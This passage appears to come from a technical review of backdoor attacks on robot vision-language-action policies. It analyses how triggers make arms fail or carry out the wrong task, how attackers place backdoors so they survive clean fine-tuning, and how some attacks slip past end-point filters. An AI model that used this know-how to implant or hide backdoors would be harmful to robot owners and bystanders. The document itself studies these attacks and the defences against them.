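A position error well under a 10 cm threshold can ruin a grasp. If a gripper opens to 8 cm and the object is 6 cm wide, a centred gripper has 1 cm of room on each side, so a sideways error of 2 cm brings a finger down on the object. In SilentDrift, Xu and colleagues treat a drift of 5 cm as enough to make a manipulation fail. The attacker chooses the offset in initial perturbation, and can use any offset that spoils the grasp but stays below 10 cm.

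The filter also measures where the arm ends up, not where the object does. Suppose the gripper misses a bowl, as it did in one of the real-arm trials, but the arm still moves to the plate and opens the gripper there. The end point is right, but the bowl hasn't moved. An and colleagues don't say whether their target location is the object to grasp or the place to put it, so it is unclear how many of the 37 runs passed because the miss was small and how many because the arm finished its route with an empty gripper.

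The result at 1.0 m is odd. If the filter caused the failure rate to fall from 100% to 91.1%, about four perturbed runs ended more than a metre from the target, although the attack is supposed to shift the arm by a small margin. The filter may instead have done nothing at this threshold, with four tasks succeeding despite the trigger. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for 45 failures in 45 runs against 41 in 45, so chance could account for the gap. A missed grasp could also lead to larger errors. The training demonstrations may never show an empty gripper next to an untouched bowl, and the arm could wander off over dozens of further predictions.

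The distances may also be wrong. An and colleagues' plot of the arm's speed shows the clean robot peaking at 6 to 7 metres per second, which is implausibly fast for a tabletop arm. If the filter's distances have the same scaling problem, a nominal 10 cm could be only a centimetre or two. More of the 37 runs would then have to be cases where the gripper reached the right place empty, rather than small misses.

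### What a tighter threshold would cost

Lowering the threshold to 2 or 3 cm would reject some good runs, because they do not all end that close to the target. In the bowl task on the real arm, the robot picks up the bowl by its rim. If the bowl has a radius of 6 cm and its rim is 5 cm above the plate, the gripper is √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 cm, from the centre of the plate just after placing the bowl there. A 10 cm threshold leaves about 2 cm to spare, but a 5 cm threshold rejects every perfect run. The defender could work out a separate expected end point for each object and grasp, but that requires much more knowledge of the task.

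Successful placements also vary. Huang and colleagues count their attack as having put a cup on a plate if the cup is within 5.2 cm of the plate's centre. If harmless placements were spread evenly over that disc, a 3 cm threshold would reject two thirds of them, since 1 − 3²/5.2² is 0.67. Real placements probably cluster nearer the centre, so the loss would be smaller, but An and colleagues tested no threshold below 10 cm.

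Errors in the estimated target location make this worse. If the vision system can be off by 2 cm, a filter with a 5 cm threshold may reject a run that ends just over 3 cm from the true target and accept one that ends 7 cm away.

The number of false rejections an owner can tolerate depends on how often the trigger appears. If the trigger appears in one run in a thousand and the filter wrongly rejects one harmless run in a hundred, a thousand runs will produce about ten false alarms and at most one real detection.

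Xu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a monitor they have proposed, but not built, to defend against SilentDrift. It would track where the gripper is relative to the objects around it. When the gripper came close to an object, the monitor would either cut the action chunk short, so that the policy took in a new image, or run a second visual check. A strict setting would interrupt harmless movements too often, and a loose one would miss a slow drift. But an interruption disrupts the task much less than a rejected run, because the robot takes a new image and carries on, so more false alarms could be acceptable than with an end-point filter. Xu and colleagues expect the monitor to need detailed training examples of near misses and to add delay to the robot's control.

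### When the arm completes the wrong task

Whether the filter catches a redirection attack depends on which target it uses. In the GoBA attack by Zhou and colleagues, the arm sets a box down on the right side of the work surface when it should be putting soup in a basket. If the filter measures from the basket, it will probably reject the run. If it accepts any plausible object or any normal part of the workspace as a target, the run passes, because picking up a box and setting it down is normal for such a robot. *TMT* makes the general point that harmless and malicious runs can contain the same actions, and that the goal of those actions distinguishes them.

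Even a filter that compares the arm's final position with the instructed destination fails if the attack ends at that destination too. In one real-arm task by Huang and colleagues, the instruction was to put a blue bowl on a white plate, and the trigger was meant to make the arm put a blue cup on the same plate instead. The arm did this in 12 of 20 triggered trials, and each of those ended with the gripper at the instructed destination. Their simulated attack on LIBERO-Object also ends at the instructed destination, because the attacker's item and the instructed item both go in the basket.

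A defender can close this gap by checking the object instead of the arm. Huang and colleagues score their own attack with a full goal check of this kind. The correct object must have risen at least 5 cm and left the gripper. It must touch the plate but not the table, lie within 5.2 cm of the plate's centre and stay nearly still for 12 consecutive steps.

A rule like this, applied to the instructed bowl, should reject all the FlowHijack near misses on that task, because the bowl is not on the plate in any of them. The FlowHijack test is therefore evidence against using a tolerance on the arm's end point, but not against checking outcomes in general. On a real robot, however, a goal check requires reliable perception of which object is which and what is touching what, and it can only reject a run after the arm has acted. It would also reject the 2% to 6% of clean runs that these policies fail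 anyway, so a rejection would not show that the policy has a backdoor.

A run can also reach its goal and do damage on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of safety violations along the trajectory, covers fifteen policies with a mean success rate above 90% on tabletop tasks. Between 18% and 28% of their episodes were unsafe, with violations such as excessive contact or disturbing a bystander object. An attacker who wants the arm to knock over a glass on its way to the plate does not need to change the end point, so only a check along the whole path could detect the attack.

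An and colleagues appear to have run the only published test of an end-point, workspace or goal check against a robot backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning, image compression and blur against their attack. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) proposes "task-aware spatial filtering", which cleans suspicious regions of the camera image but does not check where the arm goes. *TMT* compares its detector with ten others, none of which uses the location of the task's target.

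The closest of those ten is random network distillation, which learns from harmless runs which robot states are familiar and flags unfamiliar ones. When *TMT* fitted it on harmless runs from all the tasks, it detected 99.2% of BadVLA runs and 85.8% of GoBA runs, with a false-rejection rate of 3.4%. When it was fitted on only three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven, it detected 1.4% of BadVLA runs and 0.6% of GoBA runs, and it rejected 37.4% of the harmless runs in the GoBA test. On a real arm, it detected every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm, perhaps because all four tasks in that experiment were similar pick-and-place jobs. Target-position filtering avoids the problem with unfamiliar tasks only if someone supplies a trusted target for each one.

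## Fine-tuning on clean data: what the experiments found

Clean fine-tuning avoids the main difficulty with the end-point filter because it doesn't require a trusted target for each task. The owner needs only demonstrations without the trigger, which many owners already collect to adapt a downloaded policy to their own robot. Clean fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it could in principle remove a backdoor, which a filter cannot do. Neural networks tend to forget behaviour that is absent from new training data, so a hidden response to an inverted cup might also fade.

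Researchers have tested clean fine-tuning in two situations. In one, a finished policy gets more training on tasks it can already do, as an owner who suspects a backdoor might try. In the other, a user teaches a tampered base model new tasks, which is the usual reason for fine-tuning a downloaded model. In some tests the backdoor almost disappears, and in others the robot still fails nearly every triggered run. How the attacker implanted the backdoor seems to matter more than how long the clean training lasts.

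### More training on the same tasks

An and colleagues trained FlowHijack policies for two LIBERO suites on clean data for up to 10,000 more steps. Each step updates the weights once, using a small batch of examples. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. The clean data were probably demonstrations of the same tasks, because the policies completed at least 94% of clean runs before the extra training. The ASR is the plain failure count, and all figures are percentages.

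| Clean steps | Clean success, LIBERO-Goal | ASR, LIBERO-Goal | Clean success, LIBERO-Spatial | ASR, LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0 | 100 | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 94.3 | 100 | 95.6 | 72.8 |
| 3,000 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 64.7 |
| 5,000 | 94.5 | 69.8 | 96.2 | 58.2 |
| 10,000 | 94.7 | 67.7 | 96.1 | 55.6 |

The first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning barely changed the ASR. By 5,000 steps, it had fallen by 30.2 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal and 15.1 on LIBERO-Spatial, most of the eventual drops of 32.3 and 17.7 points. At the end, the robot completed about a third of the triggered runs on LIBERO-Goal, up from none, and 44% on LIBERO-Spatial, up from 27%. Ordinary failures account for little of the remaining ASR, since the success rate on triggered runs is still lower than on clean runs, in relative terms, by 65.9% on LIBERO-Goal and 53.8% on LIBERO-Spatial.

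An and colleagues conclude that the backdoor resists clean fine-tuning. That is fair for training of this length, but it is unclear whether the ASR had stopped falling. It fell by two to three points over the last 5,000 steps. The paper doesn't say how many runs this test used, but even with 500 runs per figure, the difference could be chance. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also have been shrinking. An and colleagues trained their other models with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate towards zero. If they used one here that ended at 10,000 steps, the first half of training had 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so the second half could change the weights much less. Longer training at a constant rate would show whether the ASR keeps falling.

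The starting figures are for pose-locking with an object-state trigger. An and colleagues give no fine-tuning results for initial perturbation, the variant that mostly evades their end-point filter. The evidence that FlowHijack survives both defences therefore comes from two different variants.

They also don't report using the two defences together, although this would be easy to do. The 10 cm filter let 17.8% of pose-locked failures through. If it let the same share through after 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, 12% of triggered runs (0.178 × 0.677) would fail unnoticed. The real share could be higher, because a partly corrected policy may end its failed runs closer to the target, where the filter accepts them.

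An owner who doesn't know the trigger could not tell whether this training was removing the backdoor. The owner could measure only clean success, which rose by less than one point on both suites. Clean success was about the same after 1,000 steps, when the backdoor was still intact, as after 10,000.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on a backdoor that redirects the robot. In their LIBERO-Spatial attack on OpenVLA-OFT, the trigger is a cup, and the arm puts it on a plate instead of doing the instructed task. They continued training the finished policy on clean data for 1,000 or 5,000 steps, then ran 500 clean and 500 triggered episodes for each version. The last column, which is not in their paper, is target success divided by clean success.

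| Clean steps | Clean success | Target success | Target success ÷ clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 77.4% | 81.8% |
| 5,000 | 90.2% | 73.4% | 81.4% |

Huang and colleagues caution that part of the drop in target success probably reflects a loss of general skill. The last column is a rough way to separate that loss from a weakening of the backdoor. It falls by nine points in the first 1,000 steps and then hardly moves. The next 4,000 steps made the robot worse at its own tasks and at the attacker's task in about the same proportion, so there is little sign that they weakened the backdoor further. The comparison is rough because putting the cup on the plate may be more or less sensitive to a loss of skill than the ordinary tasks are. Slightly blurring the camera image lowered target success about as much as all 5,000 steps did.

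The early steps had the most effect here, but almost none on FlowHijack. This may be partly due to the choice of measure. A target success requires the arm to complete the whole wrong task, so a slight weakening at any stage lowers the figure. A pose-locked arm still fails its task even if the pull towards the fixed pose weakens somewhat.

Target success also does not measure how often the robot still fails the instructed task. Before clean fine-tuning, it failed in 96.2% of triggered runs, and Huang and colleagues do not report the failure rate afterwards.

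The modest effect in both tests is a little surprising. Chen, Long and colleagues (*ATAAT*, 2026) attribute the failure of earlier attack methods to conflicts between training objectives, and Huang and colleagues designed their attack to reduce such conflicts. If clean training hinders a backdoor while the policy is learning it, one might expect more clean training to erase it afterwards.

### New tasks for a tampered base model

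In the INFUSE study by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker can change any weight of the base model before release, but never sees the user's data and cannot change the model afterwards. To make the backdoor survive the user's fine-tuning, the attacker puts it in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least.

Zhou and colleagues implanted the backdoor using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks separate from the four test suites. Then, acting as the user, they fine-tuned the model on clean demonstrations from each suite. The main paper does not report the number of fine-tuning steps, but the training must have been substantial, because the OpenVLA policies completed 92% to 98% of clean runs on the new tasks.

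They tested three other attacks the same way: BadNet, Adversarial-VLA and BadVLA. BadNet, adapted from an early attack on image classifiers, pairs a fixed patch in the image with a malicious action. Adversarial-VLA trains the policy to move as far as possible from the correct action when the trigger is present. The table gives OpenVLA's clean success rate and then its triggered success rate, in percent, after the user's fine-tuning. The ASR uses the normalised formula.

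| Suite | No attack | BadNet | Adversarial-VLA | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 96.9 / 96.2 | 92.5 / 91.0 | 94.7 / 70.5 | 92.4 / 54.0 | 95.6 / 2.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.1 / 96.6 | 97.2 / 92.4 | 98.5 / 62.5 | 95.5 / 60.6 | 98.0 / 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.5 / 95.5 | 91.5 / 78.5 | 90.6 / 76.4 | 75.5 / 67.8 | 94.0 / 5.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 90.5 / 88.6 | 89.2 / 64.5 | 85.0 / 66.4 | 92.2 / 5.4 |
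| Average ASR | – | 7.8 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 95.3 |

Clean fine-tuning works against some backdoors. A chart in Zhou and colleagues' paper shows that the attack success rate of the earlier attacks drops sharply after fine-tuning, and BadNet's trigger then lowers the robot's success rate by less than five points on every suite except LIBERO-Goal. Zhou and colleagues call this removal, but they did not try to reactivate the backdoors, so the training may only have suppressed them.

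At the other extreme, INFUSE's backdoor largely survives fine-tuning. Even after the user has taught the robot new tasks, it completes at most 5.4% of triggered runs on any suite. A plot of the arm's path shows that fine-tuning bends the triggered movement part of the way back towards normal, but the task still failed, so the correction hardly lowers the ASR.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the backdoor's placement matters by implanting it in different parts of OpenVLA. When they spread it over the whole model, the average ASR after the user's fine-tuning was 42.2%. When they put it only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, the average was 10.8%, and even that overstates the remaining effect. On LIBERO-Object, the policy with the second version completed its task in 76.0% of runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it, so the trigger did no measurable harm. The normalised formula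 still gives an ASR of 15.3% there because the policy had become worse at the tasks in general.

The attack also worked on π0.5, which generates actions by flow matching, as π0 does. The average ASR after fine-tuning was 85.9%. Part of the gap between this and OpenVLA's 95.3% comes from the formula, which lowers the score when clean success falls. The backdoored π0.5 policies completed 90.7% of clean runs on average, compared with 96.8% for the unpoisoned model. The trigger's effect averages 91.0% when measured as the loss relative to clean success. The six-point drop in clean success might make a careful user suspicious, but it might also look like ordinary variation between training runs.

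For a third model, SpatialVLA, the user's data came from Bridge, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations, and the tests took place in a simulator called SimplerEnv. The ASR averaged 91.7% over four tasks, but the robot did poorly on three of them even without the trigger. When the robot had to put a spoon on a towel, the trigger lowered success from 14.6% to 1.0%, which is an ASR of 82.1% by the formula. The eggplant-in-basket task is much better evidence, because success fell from 96.0% to zero.

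The real-robot results have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues used OpenVLA-OFT on a Franka arm for three tasks: knocking an object over, covering one with a towel, and putting one in a box. INFUSE's ASR averaged 79.8% after fine-tuning, but clean success averaged only 28.3%, close to the unpoisoned model's 29.3%. On the box task, success fell from 18% to 2% when the trigger was present.

All the percentages for individual tasks on the real arm are whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 trials per condition. If there were 100, chance is very unlikely to explain INFUSE's effect on any of the three tasks, but it could explain two of BadVLA's three results, where success fell from 43% to 32% and from 24% to 18%. The arm experiment is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning outside a simulator. It is weaker evidence of how such a backdoor would affect a robot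 that does its job reliably.

### Two conflicting results for BadVLA

*BadVLA* introduced the attack of the same name and reports that it survives fine-tuning on new tasks. Its policies had average ASRs between 90.6% and 97.9% after retraining on other LIBERO suites. Zhou and colleagues measured 31.7% using the same ASR formula. Both results could be right because of how the attack works.

The first of BadVLA's two training stages changes only the perception part of the model, which in OpenVLA is the layer that passes image features to the language model. It keeps this layer's output for clean images close to that of an untouched copy, while pushing its output for triggered images far away. This stage lowered the cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and those of the same image with a trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

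In the second stage, the attacker freezes this perception layer, and the rest of the model learns the tasks from normal features only. When the trigger appears, that part of the model receives features unlike any in its training, and the arm gradually drifts off course.

The attack therefore includes clean fine-tuning as its second stage, which consists of 30,000 training steps on clean demonstrations, three times as many as in An and colleagues' longest test. The backdoor survives this stage because the layer that holds it cannot change. Without this stage, the robot completes no tasks.

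*BadVLA* tested whether the backdoor survives retraining by implanting it in a policy for one suite and then retraining the policy on another. The retraining was necessary because the policies otherwise completed none of the other suites' tasks. The published averages include the original suite, whose figures are the same before and after retraining. Without that suite, the attack success rate averages about 93% over the twelve moves from one suite to another.

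Even this understates how well the backdoor survived. Take the policy that moved from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Goal, which has the lowest ASR of the twelve, 71.2%. Its clean success was 70.0%, and the unpoisoned model's was 98.3%. The normalised formula multiplies two factors:

ASR = (1 − T/T₀) · C/C₀ = (1 − T/T₀) · 70.0/98.3 = (1 − T/T₀) · 71.2%

The published ASR is exactly 71.2%, so T, the success rate with the trigger, must be zero. The ASR is below 100% only because the policy was still mediocre at its new tasks. The same calculation gives T = 0 for nine of the other eleven moves. The remaining two are at the formula's cap of 100%, which could hide one or two successful triggered runs.

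In Zhou and colleagues' test, by contrast, the fine-tuned BadVLA policies completed 54% to 68% of triggered runs on OpenVLA. A gap this large must come from differences in the protocols.

The most likely cause is which weights each group allowed to change. If retraining had altered the perception layer, at least a few triggered runs should have succeeded by accident. One would expect zero successes if the layer stayed frozen, as it does in the attack's second stage, but *BadVLA* doesn't state whether it was frozen during retraining. Zhou and colleagues write that the attack depends on the attacker being able to influence the user's fine-tuning, but the user in their own experiment takes no instructions from the attacker.

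The protocols also differ in their triggers and training tasks, which could matter. The policies retrained in *BadVLA* probably had a pixel-block trigger, because they start from the same clean success rates as the paper's other policies with that trigger. Zhou and colleagues favour ordinary objects such as a blue mug. When An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0, it worked far better with white pixels than with a change in the scene. Zhou and colleagues also implanted the backdoor in a base model trained on 90 tasks, while the policies in *BadVLA* had learned only ten. A policy trained on more varied scenes might cope better with unfamiliar features.

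The frozen-layer explanation is in doubt because Zhou and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the perception layer very little, so the backdoor might survive even if that layer were free to change. Retraining the same BadVLA policy twice on the same clean data, once with the perception layer frozen and once with it free, could settle the question. Until someone does this, an owner who freezes the image-processing part of a downloaded model to save computing time should assume that a BadVLA backdoor will survive.

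### The results side by side

Some attacks have been tested against other defences but not against clean fine-tuning. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger. It reports a test of fine-pruning, which in its original form removes some of a network's neurons and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data, but it describes only the removal. The attacker poisons the demonstrations that the owner uses for fine-tuning, so the owner unknowingly implants the backdoor. To apply clean fine-tuning, the owner would need a second round of training on demonstrations from a more trusted source.

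In *DropVLA*, Xu and colleagues moved a policy from LIBERO-Spatial to LIBERO-Goal with no further training, and the red mark still made the gripper open in 96.3% of the runs that got far enough to test it. The backdoor therefore carried over to new tasks, but the experiment didn't test whether it would survive training on them.

The table shows the measured effects of clean fine-tuning, in percent. It uses three different measures, so rates are comparable only between rows that use the same one. Where a row covers several suites or tasks, the figures are averages. A dash means the paper's results tables give no rate from before fine-tuning.

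| Attack | Policy and test | Clean training after the attack | Measure | Before | After | Clean success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowHijack, pose-locking | π0, LIBERO-Goal | Probably same tasks, 10,000 LoRA steps | Failure count | 100 | 67.7 | 94.7 |
| FlowHijack, pose-locking | π0, LIBERO-Spatial | Probably same tasks, 10,000 LoRA steps | Failure count | 73.3 | 55.6 | 96.1 |
| Redirection to a cup | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 1,000 steps | Target success | 86.4 | 77.4 | 94.6 |
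| Redirection to a cup | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Spatial | 5,000 steps | Target success | 86.4 | 73.4 | 90.2 |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| INFUSE | π0.5, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 85.9 | 90.7 |
| INFUSE | SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | Bridge dataset | Normalised ASR | – | 91.7 | 40.8 |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | Real-arm tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 79.8 | 28.3 |
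| INFUSE's backdoor, spread over the whole model | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 42.2 | 92.2 |
| INFUSE's backdoor, in the parts that change most | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 10.8 | 85.3 |
| BadNet | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 7.8 | 92.9 |
| Adversarial-VLA | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 27.4 | 93.3 |
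| BadVLA, tested in the INFUSE study | OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 31.7 | 87.1 |
| BadVLA, tested in the INFUSE study | π0.5, four LIBERO suites | New tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 45.2 | 88.5 |
| BadVLA, tested in the INFUSE study | SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | Bridge dataset | Normalised ASR | – | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| BadVLA, tested in the INFUSE study | OpenVLA-OFT, Franka arm | Real-arm tasks | Normalised ASR | – | 36.6 | 28.0 |
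| BadVLA, original test | OpenVLA, twelve moves between LIBERO suites | New tasks, perception layer possibly frozen | Normalised ASR | 98.8 (original suites) | 93.3 | 90.7 |

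## Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

A model with only two weights shows how a backdoor can outlast thousands of steps of clean training. Let the output be

y = wx + vt

Here x is the position of an object, y is the position the gripper moves to, and t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w does the task and v is the backdoor. With w = 1 and v = 5 cm, the gripper goes to the object in a clean scene and lands 5 cm to one side of it when the trigger is present.

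Training moves each weight against the gradient of the error. If the demonstrated position is y* and the loss is L = ½(y − y*)², the gradients are

∂L/∂w = (y − y*) · x

∂L/∂v = (y − y*) · t

On clean data t is always 0, so the gradient on v is exactly zero, regardless of how large the error is or how many demonstrations the owner collects.

Only weight decay still affects v. This is a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and in its common "decoupled" form it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay rate. An and colleagues trained their models with a learning rate that peaked at 2.5×10⁻⁵. They don't state a decay rate, but 0.01 is a common default. With those values and a constant learning rate, the share of v left after 10,000 steps is

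(1 − 2.5×10⁻⁵ × 0.01)^10,000 ≈ 0.9975

The backdoor keeps about 99.75% of its strength, and the gripper still misses by 4.99 cm. Halving v would take about 2.8 million steps.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) argued that clean fine-tuning can leave backdoors in image and speech classifiers because some neurons in a backdoored network activate only when the trigger appears. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so fine-tuning on clean data leaves these neurons as they were. The proposed defence therefore removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs before fine-tuning.

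The paper's experiments only partly support the argument. Clean fine-tuning alone hardly affected a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector, lowering the attack success rate from 99.1% to 92.1%. But it lowered the rate from 77.0% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser, and from 100% to 0% in a face recogniser. If the backdoor neurons had been dormant on all clean inputs, none of these rates should have changed much.

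### When the trigger and the task share weights

FlowHijack also weakened more than the two-weight model predicts, with its ASR on LIBERO-Goal falling by about a third. This is probably because few weights in a real policy serve only the trigger. The layers that respond to an inverted cup also respond to upright cups and bowls, and the layers that produce the wrong movement are also used for correct movements.

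A small change to the model captures this:

y = w(x + kt)

Now suppose the trigger adds k to a feature that the task also uses, so the same weight w multiplies both the task's signal and the trigger's. The trigger then displaces the gripper by wk. Clean training on a new task can change this displacement even though the trigger never appears in the data. If training lowers w from 1.0 to 0.8, the displacement shrinks by a fifth, and if it raises w to 1.2, the displacement grows by a fifth.

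Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a general version of this calculation. When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the output on a triggered input changes by approximately

(gradient of that output with respect to the weights) · (change in the weights)

If the output measures how strongly the model gives the attacker's response, a negative product means that clean training weakens the backdoor, a positive product means that it strengthens the backdoor, and a product of zero means that the two don't interact. Zhu and colleagues conclude that complete removal requires training that pushes directly against the backdoor's direction in weight space and stays perpendicular to the direction of the clean task. Ordinary clean data don't guarantee either condition. Earlier work that they cite found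 that the clean and backdoor gradients of image classifiers are roughly perpendicular, in which case clean training leaves the backdoor mostly unchanged.

Huang and colleagues made the one comparable measurement for a robot policy. They compared the two gradients in OpenVLA-OFT while the policy learned its tasks and a backdoor together through one shared set of LoRA matrices. The gradients conflicted in 68% of cases, and their mean cosine similarity was −0.10, or an angle of about 96 degrees. So the task and the trigger share weights, and clean updates push against the backdoor a little more often than not.

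This may also explain why clean training can hinder a backdoor during learning but fail to erase it later. The gradient is proportional to the error. While a policy is still learning, it makes large errors on clean demonstrations, so even a slight conflict with the backdoor produces a substantial gradient against it. Once training is finished, the policy makes only small errors on tasks it already knows, and that gradient nearly disappears. Errors grow again on new tasks, which could be one reason BadNet's backdoor faded so thoroughly when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on new tasks. But nobody has measured these gradients during clean fine-tuning of a finished robot policy.

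Experiments on language models offer some support for this explanation. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with two different backdoors on the same clean sentiment-classification data. The ASR fell from 100% to 70% for the backdoor whose gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean gradients, and stayed at 100% for the one with a similarity of 0.60. They interpret this as conflicting gradients suppressing the first backdoor and aligned gradients preserving the second. But a similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so by Zhu and colleagues' formula, fine-tuning should have strengthened the first backdoor too. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the model's last layer of token representations rather than at its weights, which may explain the mismatch. Two cases are also too few to establish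 a trend.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes some backdoors that disappear when developers repeat a language model's safety training. This happens because the triggered response runs through the same internal activations as the harmful request itself, and the new training overwrites them. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as the difference between backdoored and clean weights, and notes that adding the weight change from another task can strengthen or weaken it. An owner who picks a new task for practical reasons can't know which will happen.

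### Where fine-tuning changes a policy

Zhou and colleagues attribute INFUSE's survival to its location in the model. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on four LIBERO suites and real-robot data, and compared each module before and after in three ways.

The simplest measure is the mean absolute change, the average distance that a module's weights moved:

D = average of |θ_after − θ_before|

Changing some weights affects the loss more than changing others, though, so the second measure multiplies each change by the square root of the weight's Fisher information. Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, so it is large when a small change in the weight has a large effect on the loss. If two weights each change by 0.01, and the square roots of their Fisher information are 2 and 0.01, they contribute 0.02 and 0.0001, so the second weight adds almost nothing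 to the measure.

The third measure, activation shift, compares the module's outputs before and after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fed the module the same inputs both times and measured the similarity of the outputs with a score called CKA. The score is 1 if fine-tuning hasn't changed which inputs the module treats as alike and which it treats as different. Activation shift is 1 minus this score.

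The image encoder, the language model, and the layer that passes image features between them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the robot-state projector. The action head turns the language model's output into movements, and the projector feeds in the arm's joint readings. The difference makes sense for a pretrained model, which can already recognise a bowl and mostly has to learn how to move towards it.

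These measurements are a limited guide to backdoors. They are averages per weight, but a module with a hundred times as many weights, each moving a hundredth as far, has changed just as much in total. The main paper doesn't say whether the language model was fully trained or trained only with LoRA, which would itself restrict how far it could move. And if the data used to estimate Fisher information contain no trigger, a weight like v has a Fisher value of zero, so the second measure would miss even a large change in it.

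The better evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who varied the backdoor's location and then fine-tuned each version on clean data. The table averages their OpenVLA results over four LIBERO suites. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the share of clean success that the policy loses when the trigger appears.

| Location of the backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Normalised ASR | Loss relative to clean success |
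|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable modules | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% | 42.0% |
| Modules that change much | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% | 2.7% |

This is causal evidence, because Zhou and colleagues chose the location and the survival rate varied with it. But they don't report the ASR before clean fine-tuning for the last two versions, so a low ASR afterward could mean that the backdoor faded or that it was never strong. The second explanation is plausible for the modules that change a lot, because the robot-state projector receives joint readings but no camera image. A backdoor confined to the projector and the action head would work only if the untouched image and language modules happened to pass on the information that a blue mug was on the table.

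The comparison between training only the stable modules and training the whole model is more convincing, because the attacker could train the image-processing parts in both versions. A backdoor spread over the whole model may depend partly on the action head, which the user then retrains. If the attacker keeps the action head fixed, the image and language parts must learn features that make an ordinary head produce the wrong movements, and those features may still cause wrong movements after the user retrains the head.

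However, a backdoor's location can't fully explain whether it survives clean training. BadVLA's backdoor also sits in a layer that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes, yet its ASR dropped sharply in Zhou and colleagues' test. Further training may have made the policy less sensitive to the abnormal features that BadVLA's trigger produces, even if the features stayed the same.

### The low-rank hypothesis

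An and colleagues offer a different explanation for why FlowHijack's backdoor survives clean training. They suggest that the backdoor occupies "specific, low-rank subspaces" of the weights, which this training doesn't significantly alter. They propose this in one sentence and don't test it. To support it, they cite *Neural Attention Distillation* by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), a paper on repairing image classifiers by comparing their attention maps.

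The idea is easiest to see in one layer, which multiplies a list of features h by a weight matrix W. A change of rank one responds to a single direction a in the space of features. It measures how far h extends along a, and adds a proportional amount of one fixed pattern to the output. Suppose that an inverted cup produces features along a and that clean scenes do not, so that h · a = 0 for every clean scene. A clean training step subtracts η e hᵀ from W, where e is the error signal at the layer's output. The layer's response to a is then

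(W − η e hᵀ)a = Wa − η e (h · a) = Wa

This is the same two-weight model, with the direction a replacing v and the product h · a replacing t.

The calculation shows that a backdoor's survival depends on whether clean features use its directions, not on its rank. A change of rank 100 would survive just as well as one of rank one if clean features used none of its 100 directions, and clean training could overwrite even a rank-one change if clean features used its direction. Low rank only makes it easier for a backdoor to fit into unused directions. Moreover, An and colleagues implanted FlowHijack with LoRA, so everything the policy learned in that training, including the ordinary tasks, has low rank by construction.

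Zhou and colleagues explain the backdoor's survival by which modules change during clean training, and An and colleagues by which directions change within a module. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies. If the backdoor survives because some modules hardly change, training those modules harder on the same clean data should weaken it. If it survives because clean scenes never use its direction, harder training should do little until the data include something that resembles the trigger.

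A researcher could test the hypothesis by subtracting the weights of a clean π0 from those of a FlowHijack policy trained on the same tasks and finding the main directions of the difference. If the hypothesis is right, some of these directions will be much more active in triggered scenes than in clean ones, and deleting those directions will stop the attack without hurting performance on the tasks.

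### Removed or only hidden in image classifiers

Researchers have disagreed for years about how well fine-tuning removes backdoors from image classifiers. Li and colleagues tested it on six kinds of backdoor. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data lowered the average ASR from 99.0% to 37.4%, but the final ASR ranged from 9.2% to 75.1% depending on the attack. Fine-pruning did worse, at 67.0%, perhaps because the small network had few neurons used only by the backdoor.

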